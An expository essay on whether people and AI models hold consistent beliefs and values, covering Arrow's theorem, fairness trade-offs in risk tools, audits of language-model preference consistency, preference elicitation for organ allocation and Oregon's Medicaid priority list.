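The philosopher Keith Lehrer advised people not to believe that some of their beliefs are false, since that would guarantee an inconsistency. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, replies that whether this is good advice depends on how many beliefs are involved. Someone who asserts two things and adds that one of them is false is talking nonsense. But a person has so many beliefs in total that some of them almost certainly conflict already, so she loses little by admitting that some are false, which is very probably true.

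The author's case is stronger than this reply suggests, because it doesn't depend on her claims already conflicting. Her 300 claims might be consistent with one another and still include a wrong date. The preface would then create the only inconsistency, and she would still be right to write it.

Her degrees of confidence don't conflict, however. She can be 99% sure of each claim and 95% sure that at least one is false without breaking any rule of probability. The conflict appears only when she rounds these figures to yes-or-no beliefs. So the paradox shows that a reasonable person can have inconsistent yes-or-no beliefs, but not that her degrees of confidence must be inconsistent.

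This matters when a formal procedure has to use her beliefs. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement. The author avoids absurd conclusions because she never uses all 300 claims and the preface together as premises in one argument, but a program that treated them all as certain could derive anything from them. It would need to store the probability she gives each one instead.

### Several values, one ranking

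A person with several values may have preferences that form a cycle even though she can rank her options clearly by each value. Suppose the accountant ranks her three jobs separately by each thing she cares about.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Bank | University | Charity |
| Interest | Charity | Bank | University |
| Free time | University | Charity | Bank |

Suppose a woman is comparing three jobs on pay, interest and free time, and between any two she prefers the one that is better on more criteria. She prefers the charity to the bank for its interest and free time, and the bank to the university for its pay and interest. But she also prefers the university to the charity for its pay and free time, so her preferences form a cycle.

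A cleverer way of combining the rankings wouldn't save her. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voters that applies equally well to one person's criteria. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one overall ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If every criterion puts one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
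- The overall order of two options depends only on how each criterion orders those two.
- No single criterion always gets its way.

The theorem does not apply to her table of weights because the table contains information that the three rankings lack. Suppose she rates the university 7 for pay, 4 for interest and 9 for free time. With her original weights of 5, 3 and 2, the bank scores 66, the university 65 and the charity 63, so there is no cycle. The ratings record how far apart the jobs are on each criterion, and the weights set how much a point of pay is worth in points of free time.

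Arrow's theorem therefore allows a person with several values to be consistent, but it shows that she can't get a satisfactory overall ranking from the separate rankings alone, whatever formula she uses. She has to say how much of one thing she would give up for another, or let one criterion overrule the rest.

### Three demands that can't all be met

Sometimes the values themselves conflict, and no choice of weights can satisfy them all. Suppose a parole board uses a tool that flags people as likely to reoffend. The board wants the tool to treat two groups alike in three ways:

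- A flag should mean the same thing in both groups, so that the same share of flagged people go on to reoffend.
- The tool should catch the same share of reoffenders in each group.
- It should wrongly flag the same share of the people who won't reoffend.

Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend. The table shows a tool that meets the first two demands for 1,000 people in each group.

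| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Other people flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

A person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The board could demand that the tool flag the same share of these people, 20%, in both groups, but then it would flag 160 people in group B who won't reoffend alongside the 160 who will. A flagged person would have an 80% chance of reoffending in group A and a 50% chance in group B.

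Adjusting the tool can't remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group who will reoffend, *t* the share of reoffenders flagged, *f* the share of other people flagged and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. Counting the people in each category gives

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

If *v* and *t* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, *f* must differ, unless the tool makes no wrong flags or catches nobody. Alexandra Chouldechova drew attention to this equation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. Their three conditions can all hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

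The equation also applies to a parole officer who decides by feel, because it depends only on the decisions, not on how he made them. He may never notice that the three demands conflict, since he never has to write them down. A board that does write them down will find that it can't meet all three, and will have to decide which kind of unequal treatment is worse.

### What Gödel's theorem leaves open

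People sometimes cite Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, as proof that nobody can be sure of being consistent. The theorem concerns formal systems that can do basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. If such a system is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

The theorem doesn't imply that any of these systems is inconsistent, or rule out a proof of consistency in a different system. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic using a principle that ordinary arithmetic can't prove. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor reassurance, since an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own consistency.

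Gödel's theorem has even less to do with everyday consistency. Anyone can check the accountant's three beliefs about the choir by going through eight combinations of true and false, and her preferences by drawing three arrows. Checking a hundred statements might take too long, but the theorem isn't about how long a check takes.

### Beliefs in separate files

Of these obstacles, the difficulty of searching through everything one believes probably affects ordinary people most. Cherniak argues that rationality doesn't require this search. His standard, *minimal rationality*, requires a person to remove only some of her inconsistencies and draw only some of the useful conclusions from her beliefs. Someone who did neither wouldn't count as having beliefs at all, but doing both perfectly would take unlimited memory and time.

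His argument starts from the structure of memory. People can actively think about only half a dozen or so items at once, and they can compare beliefs only while holding them in mind together. Searching the whole of long-term memory would take too long, and searching a random part of it would rarely turn up anything relevant. Memory therefore has to group beliefs by subject, so that the useful ones tend to come to mind together. As a result, people overlook conflicts and connections between beliefs in different groups.

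Cherniak's examples show how serious those consequences can be. In one, a man knows that flames ignite petrol, but he lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. He remembers matches as a way of seeing in the dark and doesn't connect them with starting fires. For at least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds left clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot meant the bacteria weren't growing. They regarded mould as a laboratory nuisance and didn't ask whether it was releasing something that killed bacteria.

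Cherniak concludes that "global rationality requires some local irrationality". He adds that this shows only that memory must be divided into compartments in some way, not that human memory strikes the best balance. Too many small compartments would leave a person with unrelated scraps of belief, and a few sealed ones would make her more like several people.

If Cherniak is right, people can become more consistent by bringing related beliefs to mind together. He describes experiments by the psychologist William McGuire, who found that just asking people to state related beliefs made those beliefs more consistent. This supports writing values down, since a table lets the accountant see her pay, evenings and interests together, though it won't help with anything she leaves out.

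Other philosophers, including David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, go further and divide a person's beliefs into fragments. Each fragment is consistent but can contradict the others, and different fragments guide her on different occasions. Hoek, in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, thinks this allows too much. A person could believe something in one fragment and its opposite in another, so we couldn't infer anything about what she doesn't believe from what she does. She might also switch fragments in the next five minutes and act quite differently.

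Hoek suggests that beliefs are answers to questions, and that the answers have to match wherever the questions overlap. Someone who thinks today is 13 March must also think it is March, because the month is part of the date. If she has views on how old Alice and Bob are, and on how old Bob and Carmen are, the two sets of views must agree on Bob's age. But she needn't have an answer to every question her beliefs could settle.

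Hoek gives the example of Joe, who knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is on Wednesday. Joe hasn't asked himself what he is doing on Wednesday. When someone else asks, he looks in his diary, finds the evening blank and concludes that he is free. For Hoek, Joe can be minimally rational and still have inconsistent beliefs. To find the mistake, he needs to ask a question that brings the party and the date together. This is more practical than checking all his beliefs, although he still has to think of the right question.

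### Consistency as a distant limit

Minimal rationality lowers the standard to one people can meet. Another approach keeps the high standard but gives the thinker unlimited time to reach it. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, takes this second approach. It describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

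The program treats its probabilities as prices in a market. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to a statement and 60% to the statement's opposite. A trader can sell a $1 bet on each for 60 cents, collecting $1.20, and will pay out exactly $1 whichever is true. If the prices stayed the same, she could make 20 cents a day forever. The program sets its prices so that no trader who uses a fast strategy and can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it.

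Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that such a program exists and that its probabilities become fully consistent in the limit, though they may still conflict on any particular day. A trader can make only a limited amount of money from the program's mistakes. The program is also far too slow for practical use.

Over time, the program becomes almost certain that no proof below a certain length derives a contradiction from the axioms it works from, and that length can grow as fast as any computable function. This doesn't break Gödel's theorem, because the program gives a probability and not a proof. The work shows that a thinker with limited time can improve steadily without ever being completely consistent, though this is little reassurance to someone who has to make a decision soon.

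### Are machines more consistent than people?

A program that gives every job a total score and picks the highest can't produce a cycle, so nobody has to check its choices for conflicts. Language models don't usually choose this way, so researchers have to test whether their answers are consistent.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for a set of values that would explain the answers. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest had fewer than 1% of the possible cycles in their preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

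A later audit found much less consistency. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. They then asked the models for the most the person would pay for one item and, separately, how much the price of one of two offers would have to change for the person to like both equally.

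Suppose room A costs $180 and room B costs $100. When asked about each room separately, a model estimates that a guest would pay up to $200 for A and $150 for B. A would then leave her $20 better off and B $50 better off, so B is the better deal by $30. When asked to compare the two offers directly, a consistent model would estimate that B could cost $30 more before she stopped preferring it. If it instead estimates that B would have to be $10 cheaper to match A, it is recommending A, and no single value for each room can explain all three estimates.

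The researchers asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, to separate lasting conflicts from random variation. They divided the questions into nine groups and tested whether one set of values could account for a model's answers in each group. Five models failed in all nine groups, and the sixth failed in four. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the average price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels.

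The two ways of asking gave clearly different answers in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, the answers clearly favoured opposite offers. A shopping assistant built on one of these models might therefore book a different room if its designer worded the question differently.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues. Ford and colleagues point out that a model can rank options without any cycles and still give amounts of money that don't add up. Their test was harder, and it asked models to speak for someone else, whereas Mazeika and colleagues asked models for their own preferences. Ford and colleagues also assumed that a dollar is worth the same to the person however much she has already spent, which may not be true of someone on a tight budget. Stronger models have come out since the audit and may do better.

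Ford and colleagues didn't test any people, so their audit can't show whether models are less consistent than the users they represent. People also give different prices when a question is worded differently. But the audit cites earlier research that found serious violations of transitivity were rare after allowing for random variation in people's answers. Ford and colleagues suggest giving people and models the same items and questions, which would also show whether they make mistakes on the same comparisons.

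## Can people state their values precisely enough to be optimised?

The accountant chose her own weights of 5, 3 and 2, and she could change them if she disliked the result. A program that allocates donor organs, like the one Britain already uses for livers, applies its weights to thousands of patients. To tune such a program to people's values, someone must first obtain those values as numbers, which researchers call *elicitation*. Arrow's theorem rules out working from a separate ranking on each criterion, so the questions put to people have to show how much of one thing they would give up for another.

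### Four ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask people for their weights directly. But "pay counts for 5 and free time for 2" means little until someone says what a point of each stands for. If the pay scale runs from 20,000 to 75,000 a year, pay deserves more weight than if it runs from 48,000 to 70,000, because the difference between the bottom and top of the scale is larger. A person who feels that pay is important may have no range in mind.

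Trade-off questions, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), are about amounts instead. Suppose a job pays 70,000 a year for a 50-hour week. The accountant has to name the salary at which a 40-hour job would be exactly as good. If she says 62,000, working ten fewer hours a week is worth 8,000 a year to her, and her weights must reflect that. The answer is easy to interpret but hard to give, because she has to find the exact salary at which she has no preference between the two jobs.

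In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty published in 1977, people judge how many times more important one criterion is than another. Suppose the accountant says that pay is twice as important as interest, interest twice as important as free time, and pay three times as important as free time. Her answers conflict slightly, since the first two imply that pay is four times as important as free time. One way to reconcile them is to multiply each criterion's three ratios, counting 1 for the comparison with itself, and take the cube root. This gives 1.82 for pay, 1 for interest and 0.55 for free time, or 54%, 30% and 16% of the total.

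Comparing every pair of *n* items takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 questions, or 105 for 15 items. In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) propose choosing each question based on earlier answers and stopping once more questions are unlikely to lead to a better option. In simulations with a 5% loss tolerance, this reduced the number of follow-up questions by between 11% and 36%.

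The American transplant network used Saaty's method to help set its priorities. Participants saw two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and decided which mattered more if all else was equal, according to the network's description, quoted in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026). This has the same weakness as asking for weights directly, since nobody can sensibly compare blood type with distance without knowing how many miles are involved.

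The remaining method is to show people two complete options and ask which they prefer, so they never have to give a number. A program then finds the weights that best explain their choices, often with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of choosing an option rise as its lead over the other in weighted points grows.

### How three answers narrow a weight

Suppose the accountant cares only about pay and free time, and rates each job out of 10 on both. Let *w* be her weight on pay and 1 − *w* her weight on free time. At the start, *w* could be anything from 0 to 1. Each row of the table shows two jobs she is offered, with the rating for pay first.

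| Job offered | Alternative | She should take the job offered if | Her choice | Possible values of *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | 4 and 8 | *w* > 0.5 | Job offered | 0.5 to 1 |
| 7 and 3 | 6 and 6 | *w* > 0.75 | Alternative | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 8 and 2 | 5 and 7 | *w* > 0.625 | Job offered | 0.625 to 0.75 |

In the middle row, for example, the job offered scores 7*w* + 3(1 − *w*) and the alternative scores 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*). The job offered scores higher only if *w* > 3(1 − *w*), which means *w* must be above 0.75. Each answer halves the range, so ten well-chosen questions would determine her weight to within a thousandth. Her original weights of 5 for pay and 2 for free time make *w* about 0.71, which fits all three answers.

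She may not need that much precision. She rated the bank 9 for pay and 3 for free time, and the charity 5 and 7. On these two criteria the bank wins whenever *w* is above 0.5, so her first answer was enough to decide between them.

The most efficient questions are also the hardest to answer, because a program can halve the range only by offering two jobs that look about equally good on the evidence so far. She is most likely to answer these questions differently on another day. A mistaken answer to the first question would have excluded her real weight, and no later answer could have restored it unless the program allowed for mistakes.

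### Prices, bets and birds

The way researchers ask a question can also change what people seem to want. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets. One bet in each pair had a better chance of winning, and the other had a bigger prize. People chose between them and later priced each bet separately. Those who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one.

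Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had done this with the following pair.

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11 in 36 | 1,600 points | 150 points | 385 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35 in 36 | 400 points | 100 points | 386 points | 400, 400, 400 |

He chose Bet B all three times, yet he always bid more for Bet A. His bids for Bet B equalled the most it could pay. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. A program would give him Bet A if it learned his values from his bids, but Bet B if it learned them from his choices.

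Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who name a price for a bet start from the prize and adjust downwards, so the prize dominates the price. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. The researchers varied whether people were buying or selling, and whether they played for real or for an hourly wage. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) then repeated the experiment in Las Vegas, so the evidence does not come only from students in a laboratory. Lichtenstein and Slovic didn't think the behaviour had to be called irrational, but a program needs one set of values, and the student's choices and prices had given two.

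Large numbers cause a different problem. According to *Scope Insensitivity*, three groups of people said how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. They offered $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, so the amount per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. One explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil and pay according to how the picture makes them feel.

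Each group saw only one number, so nobody contradicted themselves, and $80 may just be what people will give to a good cause. But a program that treated the answers as the value of the birds would spend no more than $8 to save an extra 198,000 of them. Economists disagree about how typical such results are. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a reply to critics of this kind of survey, cites more than 30 tests that used separate groups, many more than the critics had acknowledged.

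### The same patients on different days

People also change their answers when the question stays the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 choices, six of which were repeated in every session with the patients and their details in a new order. The larger of their two studies analysed answers from 52 people, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

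In one hard case, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents. The second would gain 20 years and had one elderly dependent, but had waited two years longer and would be able to work more. On average, people departed from their own usual choice in this case 14% of the time. The rate was 12% to 14% for all three hard cases, and 1% or less for the three easy ones. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time in each of the six cases.

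Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this instability. People had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. In the hard cases, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice. Their choices were least stable when the weights that best fitted their other answers gave the two patients about the same score.

Boerstler and colleagues also built a model of each person from each session's answers, and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. With one type of model, the models from two of the same person's sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs. Models of two different people, built from all their sessions, agreed on about 73%. Some of the disagreement between one person's sessions arises because each session had only 60 answers. Simulated participants who followed a fixed rule agreed with themselves only 89% of the time.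 Still, a model built from one session might predict a person's later choices only slightly better than it would predict a stranger's.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar rates of change. It analysed 404 people over three to five sessions, and on average they changed their answers to repeated cases between 6% and 20% of the time. One kind of model, trained separately for each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable group, the models generally became less accurate as time passed after training.

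### Building values well or badly

Some of these changes may be improvements. Many of the more stable participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied on fewer of the patients' details as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or working out what mattered to them. A program should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those caused by thinking, but the choices look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

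People can change their answers when they have to explain them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two people changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count after an interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, but then found themselves using it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant.

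So people partly construct their values as they answer, and a survey's design affects how well they do it. Asking about only one number of birds and accepting the first reply makes it easy to do badly. A better survey would show each person all three numbers, point out to the student that his prices and choices favour different bets, and repeat the hardest questions a week later. When the Cornell students saw their conflicting choices side by side, they removed most of the conflicts, which suggests that people can use this kind of help.

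The weights a person gives under careful questioning weren't already in her head. Two good interviewers might lead her to different weights, and whoever designs the questions has some influence over the result. But she can at least see what her answers commit her to, and withdraw them if she doesn't like it.

### Values that concern a whole rule

Even someone whose answers never changed could have values that single comparisons miss. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that some values concern all of a rule's decisions taken together. People may want nobody to do badly in the long run, each group to get its fair share, or similar people to be treated the same. These values depend on who gets the other organs, which a choice between two patients doesn't show.

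Their simplest example has two people and two equally useful items, which a rule gives out one at a time. Suppose the woman answering the questions is related to one of the people, and puts 90% of her weight on equality and 10% on helping her relative.

| Who gets the items | Equality | Helping her relative | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gets both | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
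| Stranger gets both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program prompts her to choose who should get the first item. Equality is a reason to choose her relative if the stranger will get the second item, and an equally strong reason to choose the stranger if her relative will get it. She doesn't know which will happen, so the two reasons cancel out and her slight preference for her relative decides the matter. She reasons the same way about the second item. The program therefore recommends giving both to her relative, which scores 0.10 by her own values, when sharing would have scored 0.95.

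Flanigan and Si prove that if a value cancels out like this in every comparison, no number of comparisons can reveal its weight. If it cancels only partly, the program may infer the wrong preference from what remains. For example, someone who wants to split items 55/45 between two people may slightly favour the first person in each comparison, and a program that follows those answers will give that person everything.

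The proof assumes that people treat all the possibilities for the rest of the rule alike. But the woman might suppose that her relative usually does well, and favour the stranger for that reason. Her answers would then contain some evidence that she values equality, but the program could interpret them only with information about what she had supposed. Flanigan and Si suggest first asking people to describe their priorities for the whole rule, then using those priorities to interpret their choices. They haven't yet tested this.

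### Letting people say they can't choose

Most surveys of this kind also require people to pick one option. Flanigan and Si describe two situations in which a person may be unable to. She may be indifferent, as when a runaway trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, or torn, as when it will hit either her mother or 1,000 strangers. If the survey forces her to pick, the program can't distinguish her answer from a firm preference.

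Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in transcripts of interviews with 20 people about who should get a kidney. Eighteen of the transcripts contained at least one. One person had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live ten more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live 20. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the person said.

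To estimate how much is lost when undecided people are made to choose, the researchers simulated people whose true weights they knew. When undecided, some of them picked at random, some went by whichever relevant feature mattered most to them, and some favoured the candidate most like themselves. The rules a program learned from their answers did nearly as well as possible on average, losing at most 2.6% of what was at stake. But in the single worst decision, the loss was between 17% and 39% of the most that could be at stake, depending on how the simulated people had resolved their indecision.

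Admitting that two options are too close to call can be more informative than choosing between them. When the accountant preferred the job rated 8 and 2 to the job rated 5 and 7, she showed only that *w* was above 0.625. If she had said she couldn't choose, *w* would have had to be close to 0.625. In one of the simulations, a program that accepted such answers had a total error of 0.014 in its weights after 100 questions, on a scale where the maximum is 2. A program that forced a choice had an error of 0.16, even though the simulated people's forced answers were unbiased, and one that discarded undecided answers had an error of 0.34.

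Having people also say whether they were indifferent or torn made almost no difference to the speed of learning. The distinction could still matter to a hospital, which might accept a coin toss when people are indifferent but want a longer discussion when they are torn.

These gains come from simulated people who report their indecision truthfully. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say they can't choose in order to avoid thinking. There is some evidence that people use the option sensibly when the stakes are low. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people pick as many pairs of gift cards as they liked from each of 50 menus, and gave them a reason not to include a pair they liked less. For 100 of them, dropping the choices from at most 15 menus made the rest fully consistent. Of those 100, 83% were indifferent between at least two of the pairs.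 However, being indifferent between gift cards is much easier than being torn between patients.

### Asking what a transplant system should achieve

Zilberstein and colleagues argue that surveys about organ allocation should ask which outcomes people want rather than which patient should get an organ. Suppose a woman says that the sicker of two patients should get a heart because she wants fewer people to die waiting. She is stating a value, but she is also predicting that giving hearts to sicker patients will reduce those deaths, and that prediction may be wrong. The researchers therefore asked people only what the whole system should achieve, and used a computer simulation to find which rule would achieve it.

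Each question showed two imaginary sets of results that differed in the years of life gained per heart, the share of waiting patients who survive a year, the share who get a transplant within a year, the transplant rates for patients from deprived areas and for patients who are biologically hard to match, and the distance that hearts travel. Participants could prefer either set or say that it was too close to call. Asking about results partly answers Flanigan and Si's objection, because a group's transplant rate is a fact about the whole rule. But none of the listed outcomes let participants express a concern for treating two similar patients alike.

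The researchers assumed that each person's values form a weighted sum, and they proved a theorem to motivate this assumption. If the only assumption is that people never object to more of a good thing, the number of answers a program needs to find the result that best suits two people can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. In the proof, each person is satisfied only by results that do well on certain combinations of half the outcomes, and any list of acceptable combinations is possible. Finding a combination on both people's lists may require answers about a large share of all the combinations. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten outcomes from 20, and about 155 million ways to choose 15 from 30.

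The theorem is a weak reason for using a weighted sum in this study, because there are only 20 ways to choose three of the six outcomes. A better reason is that people lose patience, and a weighted sum requires only five numbers from them, since the six weights add up to 1. A table of someone's views on every combination of six outcomes at ten levels each would have a million entries.

The researchers shared the survey with members of academic communities. Twenty-six people finished it, 14 of whom had doctorates, and another 22 gave up after an average of about eight questions. Those who finished answered an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74), then ten more that tested the result. The weights learned from their answers predicted 75.8% of the test answers. On average, life-years gained received 37% of the weight, survival on the waiting list 28% and distance 4%.

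The researchers averaged the participants' weights and trained a program to allocate hearts accordingly, using records from the first three months of 2019. They then compared policies in a simulation of the rest of that year.

| | Current policy | Heart goes to whoever gains most life-years | Optimised policy | Best possible with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
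| One-year survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, deprived areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score as a share of the best possible | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The current policy therefore scored 66% of what a planner who knew the future could have scored, and the optimised policy scored 95%. Most of the improvement required no survey, since a policy that only maximised predicted life-years scored 92%. Including the participants' other values made the most difference to disadvantaged patients. Maximising life-years alone would have lowered the transplant rate for hard-to-match patients, whereas the optimised policy raised it.

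The ratios also depend on where the researchers put zero on each scale. With lower zero points that added 0.3 to every policy's raw score, the current policy would have scored 0.79 instead of 0.66, even though nobody's preferences and nothing about the order of the policies would have changed.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

A weighted sum fixes one rate of exchange for all circumstances. With the participants' average weights and the researchers' ranges, one more year of life per heart is worth about four percentage points of survival on the waiting list. The rate is the same whether survival falls from 90% to 86% or from 54% to 50%, although someone might accept the first loss and refuse the second. A weighted sum also can't include an absolute minimum, because a large enough gain elsewhere will always outweigh a loss. Nor can it represent a preference for equal transplant rates between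 two groups, because the score keeps rising with the disadvantaged group's rate even after that rate has overtaken the other group's.

Values like these may explain some of the test answers that the weights failed to predict. Others may reflect the kind of wavering that Boerstler and colleagues found. The test can't separate the two because it used new questions instead of repeating old ones. The researchers also gave language models 13 participants' written explanations. The best model predicted 79.2% of those participants' test answers, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum. The difference is four answers out of 130, which gives little reason to think that people's values really are weighted sums. It does suggest that a more flexible method won't automatically do better.

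Averaging the participants' weights also hides their disagreements. The weight on hard-to-match patients was 10% on average, but its standard deviation was 16 percentage points, so a few people must have cared about it far more than the rest. A transplant service could check how much this matters by finding the best policy for each participant's weights separately. If the best policy was much the same each time, rough weights would be good enough, just as the accountant's first answer was enough to choose between the bank and the charity. If it varied, the service would have to decide whose values should count, and it would need to hear from many more people than 26 volunteers from academic communities.

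## What happened when public bodies acted on values written into a formula?

The researchers who optimised heart transplants tested their policy only in a simulation, but public bodies have turned to formulas for real decisions. Oregon tried to use one to decide which treatments the state would buy for its poorest residents, and the United Kingdom uses one to decide which patient is offered a liver.

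### Oregon's first list

Medicaid, funded by the states and the federal government, pays for health care for Americans on low incomes. In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped Medicaid payments for most organ transplants, intending to spend the money on prenatal care for about 1,200 women and basic care for 1,800 children. That December a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, Coby Howard, died after Medicaid refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant. *Oregon’s Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011) describes the shock in the state. John Kitzhaber, a state senator who had worked as an emergency doctor, argued that thousands of poor Oregonians couldn't get even basic care, let alone transplants.

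In 1989 the legislature voted to extend Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line and to control the cost by covering fewer treatments instead of fewer people. A commission of five doctors, a nurse, a social worker and four consumers had to rank all treatments "from the most important to the least important". Legislators would then set a budget, and Medicaid would pay for treatments from the top of the list down until the money ran out.

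The commission paired each condition with a treatment, such as appendicitis with removal of the appendix. It first tried to rank the pairs by their cost per quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year in perfect health, or a longer period in worse health that people value equally. Baker (1999), in *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*, sets out the calculation, which amounts to

cost per QALY = cost of treatment ÷ [(quality of life with treatment − quality of life without it) × years the benefit lasts]

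The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) explains how the commission got the probabilities and values it needed to calculate each quality of life as an expected utility. The commission found few conclusive studies of how well treatments work, so it asked Oregon's doctors and other practitioners to estimate the chance of death, recovery and lasting symptoms after five years, with and without treatment. The values came from a telephone survey in which 1,001 Oregonians rated symptoms and disabilities from 0 for death to 100 for perfect health. On the resulting scale from 0 to 1, a year with pain, stiffness, weakness or similar discomfort counted as 0.747.

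Because the formula divides cost by benefit, a cheap treatment with a small benefit can rank next to an expensive one that saves a life. The figures below are invented.

| | Tooth cap | Emergency operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $50 | $4,000 |
| Gain in quality of life | 0.1 | 1 |
| Years the benefit lasts | 5 | 40 |
| QALYs gained | 0.5 | 40 |
| Cost per QALY | $100 | $100 |

The state could cap 80 teeth for the price of one operation and gain the same 40 QALYs. If a cap cost $45 instead of $50, it would rank above the operation.

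Baron and Ubel (2001) report in *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* that the first list ranked dental caps about the same as surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can kill the woman. Perry and Hotze add that Medicaid might have paid for dental caps but not for emergency appendix surgery.

The commission released the list in May 1990 and soon abandoned it. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the project for the state, write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the list conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, doctor or not. They recall that treatment for teeth misaligned by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. They conclude that this kind of formula can't show how important it is to treat a condition in the first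 place. The survey was meant to measure something like this importance, but it asked how bad a condition would be to have. People can answer that without saying whether the state should treat one dying patient before 80 people with broken teeth.

### Hadorn and Eddy on what went wrong

The physician David Hadorn, one of the commission's advisers, blamed cost-effectiveness itself. He pointed to the *rule of rescue*, the widely shared conviction that people should save a life in danger if they can, even when the money would do more measurable good elsewhere. In Baron and Ubel's summary of his argument, better data would not have fixed the list, because a ranking by cost per QALY leaves this conviction out. In the invented example, someone with this conviction would choose the operation over 80 tooth caps, and perhaps over any number of them.

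David Eddy, also a physician, defended the method in a 1991 article. He argued that critics were comparing one cap with one operation for ectopic pregnancy, when the real choice was between one operation and 105 caps. He also thought some surprises were inevitable, since nobody would need the analysis if they already knew the right order. He blamed much of the failure on broad categories of treatment and errors in the estimates. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter replying to his article, lists mistakes in the cost data and imprecise descriptions of health states among the causes he identified.

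Eddy accepted part of Hadorn's diagnosis. In the same letter, he also listed the rule of rescue among the values he thought the commission had omitted, but unlike Hadorn, he thought the formula could include it. People gain something from knowing that others will get the care they need, and a survey could ask how much that is worth to them. Baker doubts this would be easy, since the new questions look even harder to answer than the old ones.

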